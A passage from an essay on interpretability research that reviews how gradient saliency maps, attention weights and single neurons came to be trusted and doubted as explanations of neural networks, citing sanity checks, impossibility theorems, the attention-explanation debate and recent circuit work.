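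The benchmark has its own problems, since it judges a map of one network by training another and can miss important pixels when others carry the same information. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that it consistently favours blurry maps, which could account for part of the 11 percent. If a method removes scattered pixels, their neighbours still show roughly what was there, and Hooker and colleagues noticed that the winning methods tended to remove whole objects. The same explanation fits the results in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which ran the benchmark on small images and found that Grad-CAM did well and integrated gradients did poorly.

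### What the randomisation test measures

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the results of the randomisation test depend partly on the task. A handwritten-digit image, for example, contains only the digit. A good map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may also respond mainly to the digit, so the two maps can match even if the method is sensitive to the model.

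They designed tasks in which the right map would differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell cut digits from whole ones. In another, they joined pairs of small photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed. Its map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its maps for networks without that training highlighted both photos. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer them to guided backpropagation.

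Yona and Greenfeld accepted that an explanation must depend on the model, but concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods. Their evidence is a set of example maps on tasks they built for this purpose. A map that would look the same for a random network is still of little use to someone debugging an ordinary photo classifier, even if the choice of photos partly explains the similarity.

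Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two more objections. The first is that pure noise does extremely well on the test, because two noise maps never resemble each other. The gradients of deep ReLU networks are statistically much like noise, which may partly explain why plain gradients do well. The second is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers filter out the grass in a photo, the grass stays irrelevant however the layers above are changed. In a network with shortcut connections around its layers, the class scores before and after randomising one layer were still clearly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

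Binder and colleagues covered patches of the image with a blurred copy and measured how the output score changed. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the neurons of each layer in turn, predicted the changes substantially better than plain gradients or integrated gradients. Several of these researchers had helped to invent LRP, which does poorly on randomisation tests, so they had a stake in the outcome. But their point about noise is a mathematical result, so that stake doesn't affect its validity.

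Each test checks a different consequence of faithfulness. Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation test on ordinary photos, passes it on redesigned tasks, comes last in the retraining table and beats the plain gradient in the test that blurs patches.

Recent papers take some of this criticism into account. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still applies the randomisation test but leaves out one common similarity score because of Binder and colleagues' results, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test only as a supplementary diagnostic. The choice of score can reverse the test's result. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a paper on medical images, one kind of map still scored 0.963 on one similarity measure after full randomisation, but the overlap between its most important regions fell to 0.109, about the level expected by chance. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting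 checklist, treats both tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless for the task at hand.

### The price of scores that add up

Integrated gradients fixed the problem of flat regions by comparing the input with a distant baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this fix has a drawback. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, the best-known method based on game theory. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

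For example, suppose a loan model whose only input is income gives a score of 0.2 at the baseline of zero income and 0.6 at the applicant's income. Completeness requires the attribution to be $0.6 - 0.2 = 0.4$. This holds whether the score is still rising at the applicant's income, so that earning more would help, or peaked earlier and is now falling, so that earning more would hurt. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, and neural networks are flexible enough to include pairs of models that differ in this way.

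The theorem puts this in terms of a user who looks at an attribution and decides between two possible behaviours of the model near the input. Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity the guaranteed chance of ruling it out when it is absent. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss scores 0.5 on both and already reaches this limit.

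These are worst-case guarantees over every model the network could represent, and training might not produce the worst cases. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledged this and ran experiments, training ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether changing the feature would affect the output at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method clearly beat guessing on the image datasets.

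Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient always identifies whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change in an input, which complete and linear methods cannot guarantee. So the 2017 repair gave up the one thing people could reliably learn from the gradient. For larger changes, they recommended stating the question exactly and then querying the model directly, which is slow. Checking with better than 90 percent sensitivity whether a model responds to a 5 percent change in ten watermark pixels takes about 20,000 evaluations. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) scores groups of features instead. It proves that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions if the features are correlated, and that group scores can succeed.

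### Who kept the maps and who left them

Applied researchers kept using saliency maps and added randomisation tests to their papers. *FedXCrop* (2026), on detecting crop diseases from photos, reports the rank correlation between saliency maps made before and after randomisation. For Grad-CAM, it fell to 0.39 when the final classifier was randomised, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 when the middle and early layers were randomised as well. For SmoothGrad, it was still 0.75 and 0.81 after the first two stages. The paper calls this a partial failure and warns readers to consider it when interpreting SmoothGrad's better score for locating diseased spots. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) also includes randomisation checks in its comparison of plain gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM.

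Such a check can become a formality. *LAYER* (2025), a study of back pain, treats a drop in the average size of the scores after randomisation as confirmation that the scores reflect what the network learned. But the average could drop even if the map's pattern stayed the same.

Mechanistic interpretability was named to set it apart from saliency work, and its researchers mostly used other methods. Sawant and Krejčí's recent overview in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) clearly states the narrower claim, that a saliency map may reveal sensitivity without explaining mechanism. Yet a page earlier it describes these maps as highlighting the regions with the greatest influence on a decision, which is close to the 2013 wording.

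### Gradients inside the network

Researchers later returned to gradients for a different purpose when studying models' internals. In activation patching, researchers test whether a component matters by running a model on one sentence, replacing the component's activation with the one it had on another sentence, and recording how the output changes. This reliably measures the effect of that particular swap, but it requires a separate run for every component, and a large model has a great many.

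Attribution patching estimates all the swaps at once. If a component has activation $a$ on the first sentence and $a^*$ on the second, then

$$S(a^*) - S(a) \approx (a^* - a)\cdot\frac{\partial S}{\partial a}.$$

Every number on the right-hand side comes from one run on each sentence and one backward pass. This is the same linear approximation that Simonyan and his co-authors applied to pixels, but here the result is a prediction about a specific experiment, which researchers can carry out on the highest-ranked components.

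Saturation affects these estimates too. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier example are the activations of two components. Changing both from 1 to 0 lowers the output by 1, but the estimate is zero. Changing both from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, but the estimate is 2. Checking the top-ranked components catches the overestimate but not the false zero, because components that score zero aren't among those checked.

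Gradients have other uses in interpretability research. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes a "Jacobian lens" for reading intermediate activations (a Jacobian is a table of gradients) and gradient methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to its training examples. Neither depends on the assumption that the most sensitive pixels are the ones a model used.

### Which party was silent

The gradient assumption meets the first condition for quiet abandonment, since it was stated in print in the 2013 paper. It largely fails the third, because several people who had promoted gradient maps criticised them publicly. Klaus-Robert Müller co-wrote a 2010 paper that used gradients to explain individual decisions, and in 2022 he co-wrote Binder's paper. Been Kim co-wrote the SmoothGrad paper in 2017, and then co-wrote *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* and the papers that introduced the retraining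 benchmark and the impossibility theorems.

Andrea Vedaldi, one of the three researchers behind the 2013 paper, later criticized related methods publicly, though that is not the same as withdrawing the 2013 claim. According to Adebayo and colleagues, he and Aravindh Mahendran showed in 2016 that some backpropagation-based maps do not discriminate well between neurons, so a map meant to explain one neuron may reveal little about that neuron in particular. In 2017 he and Ruth Fong returned to the question of what a classifier relies on, this time by searching for the image region that, when blurred, most changes the classifier's output. That choice suggests he had stopped relying on the gradient map.

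It is still an open question whether Simonyan and Zisserman, and the inventors of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, meet the third condition. Calling them silent would require searching their later papers and talks.

The research community argued openly about the assumption for years, naming the papers it was responding to. The mechanistic researchers said little about it after 2020, but that isn't quiet abandonment either, because they were studying a different question and no dated text shows that they ever adopted the assumption. Applied researchers have not abandoned it. Many still read the maps as showing what a model relied on, and some now print the test results alongside.

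## Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are even easier to plot than gradients, because the model already computes them while producing its output. People who read the plots as explanations assume that a token with a high attention weight mattered more to the output than one with a low weight. Jiwei Li and two co-authors stated a broad version of this assumption in 2016, writing that attention "provides an important way to explain the workings of neural models". In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace quoted that sentence as a summary of a common view and cited six other works that had claimed attention makes models interpretable.

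### A weight multiplies a vector

The formula for attention in a transformer shows how the assumption can fail. When a head updates token $i$, it computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j.$$

An attention head derives a query vector $q_i$ from token $i$ and a key vector $k_j$ from each token $j$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$. The value vector $v_j$ is what the head would copy from token $j$ at a weight of 1. The head's output $y_i$ depends on the products $\alpha_{ij} v_j$, so the weights alone don't determine it.

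Suppose a head gives "the" a weight of 0.9 and "refund" a weight of 0.1, and their value vectors have lengths 0.1 and 5. Then "the" contributes a vector of length 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "refund" contributes one of length 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A heat map of the weights would colour "the" darkest, although "refund" contributes more than five times as much.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured attention weights and the lengths of value vectors in BERT's 144 heads on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had noticed that many heads give most of their attention to the separator, a special token that marks the end of a passage, and that changing those weights barely affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator contributed little because the heads that gave it large weights also gave it short value vectors (the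 rank correlation was −0.69). Heads seem to attend to the separator when there is no useful information to collect. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, and lengths typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, so a fiftyfold gap like the one between "the" and "refund" is extreme. The lengths were still informative, since rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while the weights showed almost no relation to how common a word was.

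They also tested a translation model by matching each English word to the German word it came from. In the best layer, choosing the German word with the highest attention weight gave an error rate of 29.8 percent, and choosing the one with the longest weighted vector reduced this to 25.0 percent. The error rate depended more on which English word they matched the weights to. The 29.8 percent came from using the word the model had just received, and using the word it was about to produce raised the error rate to 47.7 percent. So someone who plots attention weights can be wrong about which word the weights explain, as well as about what their size shows.

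Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out that, with the weights held constant, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the gradient of the head's output with respect to $v_j$. A map of attention weights therefore has the same weakness as a plain gradient map, because it shows how strongly the output would respond to a change in the vector but not how large the vector is.

### Shuffled weights and deleted words

The best-known tests, from 2019, mostly used an older kind of model built on a recurrent network called an LSTM. The LSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the hidden states, and a simple classifier turns that average into a prediction. These models have only one set of attention weights, close to the output, so they should be an easy case for using attention as an explanation.

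Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should produce different predictions. They trained models to classify texts, answer questions and judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the seven classification datasets, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47 for an LSTM, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simpler model that processes each word separately. They suspected that the LSTM's correlations were lower because each of its hidden states can contain information from the whole text, so a high weight at the position of "waste" may have little to do with that word.

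"Attention is not Explanation" then changed the attention weights while keeping the hidden states fixed. One test shuffled the weights 100 times per text. Another searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01. For one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the same score of 0.01. Such alternatives were common. The main exception was hospital notes that the model labelled as showing diabetes, where a few words determined the prediction and moving attention away from them changed it.

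Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth either, which weakens the comparison between gradients and attention. They also conceded that noise from many irrelevant words could lower the correlation between the two. But on almost every dataset, gradients agreed considerably better than attention did with the effect of deleting words, so noise is probably not the only problem.

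In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) independently tested a weaker assumption. They asked only whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that the attention layer receives, regardless of how the words were processed before that. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and checked whether the model's decision changed. Removing the highest-weighted item usually affected the output more than removing a random one, which supports the assumption. But in models that attend to whole sentences, neither removal changed the decision for 84 to 90 percent of texts. One likely reason is that several sentences in a question about sport, for example, can each be enough to identify the topic.

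Serrano and Smith next removed items in ranked order, starting from the top, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of the 16 models that mix information between words, ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight needed fewer removals for most texts than ranking by the weights themselves. In models without such mixing, attention did about as well as the gradient or better. Both teams therefore found attention most trustworthy in the simplest models, where each position still represents a word.

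### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the swapped weights. An LSTM and its attention layer learn together, but Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately, choosing new ones for each text that a trained model might never produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that account for this joint training.

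Wiegreffe and Pinter first forced the model to attend equally to every word. On two news datasets, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1) fell by less than 0.01. They concluded that these datasets can't be used to test whether attention explains a model's predictions, because attention can hardly explain a model that doesn't need it. On the diabetes notes, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They also retrained the model from eight random starting points to see how much the attention weights varied between runs. The weights hardly varied on a set of film-review sentences, but on notes about patients without diabetes they varied so much that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights looked less remarkable.

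Next they successfully trained new models to imitate the original's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb film reviews, one model scored 0.906 with clearly different weights, compared with the original's 0.902. But forcing the weights further apart made the predictions differ from the original's more than Jain and Wallace's method had suggested.

In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used the attention weights from one model to guide a much simpler model that processes each word in isolation. If the weights mark words that matter, the simpler model should perform better with them. The table gives its F1 scores.

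| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Imitating LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights improved performance on every dataset, and the imitator's weights usually reduced it, so trained attention clearly picks out words that are useful for the task. This is weaker evidence about what the LSTM itself relied on, because the imitator made nearly the same predictions with weights that were useless to another model. A person looking only at the imitator's heat maps could not have known this.

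### What counts as an explanation

The two sides agreed on most of the experimental facts. Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that identifies the words responsible for a prediction, and thought that a heat map fails if a very different one fits equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention offers *an* explanation, not necessarily the only one, and that under some definitions in the literature an explanation only has to be plausible. They therefore thought that studies that had used attention to give people plausible reasons were unaffected. But they also said that their results should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in the weights.

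Suppose a film review calls the plot dull, the acting wooden and the ending a waste of time, and any one of these remarks is enough for a negative verdict. An attention map that highlights only "waste" then gives a real reason, but a reader who expects the verdict to change when "waste" is deleted will be wrong, because the other remarks are still enough. Jain and Wallace had anticipated this case and held that the map should highlight all the reasons, though they allowed that some people might be content with one sufficient reason.

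Vashishth and colleagues argued in 2019 that text classification was a poor task for settling the dispute, because random attention weights hardly hurt it, whereas equal weights badly damage a translation model. In 2020 Grimsley and colleagues argued that attention cannot be a causal explanation by definition, because such an explanation requires changing one thing while holding the rest constant, which is impossible for attention in a trained network. Pruthi and colleagues trained models to put little attention on forbidden words while still depending on them. For anyone auditing another party's model, this is more worrying than anything in the 2019 papers, because it shows that a developer can deliberately produce innocent-looking heat maps.

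Many researchers tried to repair attention instead of giving it up. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists proposals to train the weights to be sparse, add word-level objectives to the model, or correct for the length of the value vectors. The paper includes attention in its comparison of explanation methods but does not try to justify using it. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) continued the repairs, and its title names faithfulness as the goal.

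### A recommendation to use saliency

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought that attempts to repair attention as an explanation missed the obvious alternative of saliency methods. The goal of most papers in the debate was to show a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, which is what saliency methods are for. They follow the calculation from the input words to the output, while attention weights describe one point in the middle, where each position may already contain information from other words. Computing a gradient takes one line of code, and critics had already judged attention by comparing it with gradients. Bastings and Filippova therefore asked why anyone trying to identify the most important words would not use gradients directly.

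Bastings and Filippova made their case for saliency methods in October 2020, two years after Adebayo and colleagues published their randomisation tests. They endorsed no particular method, warned that deleting words has the same drawback as deleting pixels, and noted in a single sentence that some saliency methods are unreliable or break reasonable rules. Their argument establishes that saliency methods address the right question, but not that their results are correct. Bilodeau and colleagues later proved an impossibility theorem that covers integrated gradients, one of the methods Bastings and Filippova listed.

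Bastings and Filippova wrote that asking what a particular head does in a transformer is still a legitimate research goal, even if its attention weights do not explain predictions.

### Attention patterns as part of a circuit

One of the best-known findings in mechanistic research is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. After "A B … A", it attends to the token that followed the earlier "A", which helps the model predict "B". Here the attention pattern is one step in a proposed mechanism, which researchers can test by switching the head off or altering its input. Saphra and Wiegreffe observed in 2024 that papers on circuits still present attention patterns as saliency maps of the input, but more often back them up with such causal tests.

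In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced which features in a model contribute to which others on a given prompt. In *Circuit Tracing*, they drew the results as attribution graphs, in which each arrow shows how much one feature adds to another. To make the arrows well defined, they recorded the attention weights on the prompt and held them fixed. In the formula above, changing an input normally changes both the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and the value vectors $v_j$, so there is no neat way to divide the output among the inputs. With the weights fixed, $y_i$ is a plain weighted sum, and each input's share is exact.

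The graphs therefore show what information moved between tokens but not why the attention heads moved it, as Ameisen and colleagues wrote in the same paper. When the model completed an acronym for the "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. They suspected the word mattered mainly by affecting where the heads attended, which the method could not show.

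*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), published four months later, gives a plainer example. Claude 3.5 Haiku reads a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, then "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and continues with "Sally". The earlier graph attributed this to the first "Sally", which amounts to saying that the model said "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". The paper calls this useless as an explanation because it leaves out why the model attended there.

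Their answer uses the part of the formula that the fixed weights had hidden. Before the exponential, the attention score depends on the product of a query and a key. If the activation at token $i$ is a sum of features $s_a$, and the activation at token $j$ is a sum of features $t_b$, then, leaving out some smaller terms and the scaling,

$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_{a,b} s_a^\top W\, t_b,$$

where $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term shows how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads were looking for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from what those heads could match at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and guessed common aunts' names instead.

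Sometimes a model does most of a computation by choosing where to attend. One model answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The graphs for both questions traced influence from similar features at the word "banana", so the connections alone could not explain the different answers. Different attention heads carried the information in each case. One group attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another when it did not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

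The method explains attention scores, but a token's weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. Researchers still have to look by hand for why a head did not attend somewhere, and in one multiple-choice example, error terms hid how the model had recognised the right answer. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) wrote that the field still lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token, and offered a way to split queries and keys into a few interpretable components.

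Anthropic's more recent work shows that the tokens a head attends to can be misleading. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for browsing attention patterns, forming a guess about a head and testing it. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, one head gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in an unrelated remark about having a real laugh. A heat map would have shown only that "Ivory" attended to "a", but an earlier head had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a". The later head seems to respond to places that do not belong together. When Luger and colleagues changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. They also wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country when one of them was foreign. In 98 percent of these sentences, the country's name attended most to the foreign city.

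### Attention plots in a legal application

Applied papers still present attention weights as explanations, and some cite the objections to doing so. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) predicts which laws apply to a case and presents the sentences that receive the most attention as the explanation. It cites Jain and Wallace, argues in response that an explanation need not be the only one, and claims that the weights provide partial transparency. It also tests whether removing the sentences with the highest weights changes the predictions.

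That check improves on a bare heat map. It supports the weights only if removing the highlighted sentences changes predictions more than removing others does, and Serrano and Smith's results suggest comparing several rankings rather than testing attention alone. If the deletions are what convince a lawyer, the paper could rank sentences by the effect of deleting them instead of by attention. A single paper cannot show how common this use of attention is, but it does show that a team can know the debate well and still rely on the weights.

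### What the open debate left out

The attention assumption meets the first condition for quiet abandonment because Li and his co-authors stated it in 2016, though Jain and Wallace treated that statement as a summary of what others believed. Circuit researchers partly meet the second condition. They still use attention patterns, but they test them by intervention and no longer rely on a high weight as proof that a token mattered.

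The third condition fails for the researchers whose record is clearest. Jain and Wallace disclosed in a footnote that one of them had presented attention as a source of interpretability. Sarah Wiegreffe had co-written one of the six works on their list, a 2018 paper on predicting medical codes, and a year later she published both a defence of attention and a warning about its limits. Jain and Wallace revised their paper after an online discussion that Wiegreffe and Pinter had started with a blog post, and each pair thanked the other in its paper. In the paper that introduced the method, Anthropic's team disclosed the gap left by fixed attention patterns. Establishing whether the researchers behind the other five works ever withdrew their claims would require a search of their later papers and talks.

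Under the fourth condition, a change of subject explains much of the shift. Researchers moved from LSTMs with one attention layer to transformers with hundreds of heads, and from explaining single predictions to finding out what the heads do. As they did, they largely stopped mentioning the limits of the 2019 evidence. Jain and Wallace restricted their conclusions mainly to recurrent networks, Wiegreffe and Pinter tested only LSTMs and simpler models, and Serrano and Smith warned that attention with several heads might behave differently. None of the three papers' titles mentions these limits. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues presents the dispute as a response to attention plots from transformers and BERT, a small example of the rewriting that Kuhn found in textbooks. The case against reading a transformer's attention weights as explanations is strong, but it rests more on the formula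 and on later experiments, such as those of Kobayashi and colleagues, than on the papers people usually cite for it.

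## Single neurons as units of meaning

Researchers used gradients and attention weights to explain particular outputs, but they studied single neurons to learn what a network represents in general. The strong form of the assumption behind this work is that most neurons represent one concept each. The weak form is that neurons are useful to study because only a small share of them matter on a given input and a short description covers most of what each one does.

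If most neurons respond to unrelated things, as one that responds to both French text and tennis scores does, the strong form is false. The weak form could still hold, because a researcher who sees that neuron active alongside neurons for rackets and umpires can tell that it is responding to tennis. Most of the evidence that turned researchers away from neurons counts against the strong form, and most of the recent evidence in favour of neurons supports only the weak form.

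### What the Circuits researchers claimed in 2020

*Zoom In*, the essay that launched the Circuits programme, makes a more careful claim than the strong form of the single-neuron assumption. In it, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions. A single neuron is the simplest direction, and they often found it most helpful to talk about neurons. After studying individual neurons for thousands of hours, they believed that the typical neuron is understandable, though in some cases another direction was the better unit.

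In "Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits", Olah and colleagues gave good evidence about what particular neurons detect. They made seven arguments that one family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects curves. For example, they generated images to activate these neurons and got curves, and when they rotated a photo, one neuron gradually stopped firing as the next in the family started. They also worked out from the weights how the neurons detect curves, then set weights by hand to do the same, which reproduced much of the neurons' behaviour. They acknowledged that the neurons might still respond rarely or weakly to something else.

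A neuron can respond to more than one kind of image and still be understandable. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to dog heads facing left or right, which the network detects separately and then combines. Olah and colleagues counted this as one feature. Another neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They called it polysemantic because they found nothing that the cats and cars had in common. They described such neurons as a major challenge. If two neurons have five meanings each, a single connection between them stands for 25 pairs of meanings. They hoped to "unfold" polysemantic neurons into pure ones, or to train networks without them.

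They presented all of this as speculation and compared it with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. Polysemantic neurons were already known. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a forum post that reviews the history, traces reports of them in vision models back to 2016. It also cites a 2020 finding that neurons in a small language model each responded to an average of 3.6 recognisable patterns.

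### Reading a neuron's top examples

The simplest way to find out what a neuron stands for is to collect the inputs that activate it most and ask a person what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce et al., 2021) showed that this method can easily mislead, because the same neuron can seem to have a clear but unrelated meaning in each dataset. Among Quora questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

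Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was drawn at random or contained the top examples for a neuron or a random direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but also for 27 of 33 random directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. Across four collections of text, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

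The result for random directions is as damaging as the changing labels. If nearly any direction yields a pattern, finding one is poor evidence that the network uses that direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues traced the effect partly to the way BERT arranges sentences, with each collection in its own region of the activation space and similar sentences close together within it. Similarly, the ten northernmost houses in a town will probably look alike because neighbouring houses often do, not because they are in the north, and those in the next town will share a different style.

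However, the "neurons" in this study were the 768 coordinates of BERT's final hidden state for one special token, which belong to the residual stream rather than the wide layer of an MLP. This matters because each MLP neuron passes through its own nonlinear function, which encourages concepts to line up with single neurons during training. Nothing comparable favours the stream's coordinates. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, even argues that models represent extra features in superposition in the stream but not in these neurons. The advice to check a label on several collections of text still applies to any unit.

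### Predicting a neuron from its description

A person can find a pattern in ten sentences and still be unable to predict whether the neuron will fire on the eleventh. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, turned this kind of prediction into a score. GPT-4 received passages marked with a neuron's activations and wrote a short description of the neuron. A model then received only the description and some other text, and estimated the activation at every token. If $a$ stands for the real activations and $\hat a$ for the estimates,

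$$\text{score} = \mathrm{corr}(a, \hat a).$$

A perfect description scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0. The square of the score is roughly the share of the variation that the description captures, so a description that scores 0.7 captures about half of it.

OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, had a description that captured more than half of the variation. The average score was 0.147 in the layer the team used for comparisons, according to Bau Lab's course notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

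Two other 2023 results were just as discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic had a person rate neurons from a small one-layer language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The entries of a learned dictionary scored far higher. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put the GPT-4 descriptions through a stricter test, in which a neuron had to fire on all text that refers to a concept and no other text. A neuron described as "years" that fires only on years in the 1990s would fail. A second test checked whether the neuron carries the concept to the model's output. Even the descriptions given with the most confidence had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little causal effect.

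A low score from Bills and colleagues could result from the neuron, the description or the model that made the estimates. The tools seemed to be part of the cause, since GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did, and more capable models wrote better descriptions than less capable ones. Changing the network's activation function also raised the scores, so they depended partly on the architecture.

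Other results suggested that the low scores were partly due to the neurons themselves. Scores fell sharply as the model under study grew. The team also searched the comparison layer for directions that were easy to describe, and these scored 0.718 on average, better than about 98.5 percent of the neurons. Some of that advantage was built in, because the search favoured directions with high scores. But the same tools described these directions well, so weak tools can't fully explain the neurons' low scores.

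### What a neuron adds

These methods mostly ask what makes a neuron fire, but a neuron also has an effect on the rest of the model. The output of an MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i,$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_i$ is a vector that stays the same for every input. A neuron may fire for many different reasons, but it always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation and reversed if the activation is negative.

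Shone and Dunlap (2026) used this fact to re-examine the case against neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its triggers, but in both cases it adds the token "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention John. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

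This way of measuring favours neurons because $w_i$ never changes, so a neuron's output counts as mixed only if that one vector combines several concepts. The finding is still informative, since many vectors could have been mixed. But an auditor who sees only that the "John" neuron is active can't tell whether the text is about hacking or the Bible.

### Small circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, asked how many neurons a model needs for one particular task. They gave Llama 3.1 8B incomplete sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how strongly it preferred the correct verb, "have", to "has". They ranked the neurons by estimated importance, kept the top ones and set all the others to their average activation. Let $m(M)$ be the preference of the full model, $m(C)$ the preference when only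 the chosen circuit works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ the preference when every neuron is at its average. Their measure of faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If these preferences are 5, 4.6 and 1 respectively, the circuit scores (4.6 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.9. They also checked that disabling the circuit removes the preference.

About 200 neurons were enough for a nearly perfect score on both tests, which made neurons as sparse a basis as the entries of a sparse autoencoder. Neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons partly because researchers used the coordinates of the sum $\mathrm{MLP}(x)$ as their baseline instead of the activations $a_i$. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Researchers had also usually ranked components with integrated gradients, and with that method neurons needed somewhat larger circuits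 than autoencoder entries did, even with the activations as the baseline. A newer gradient method, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear approximation, eliminated the remaining difference.

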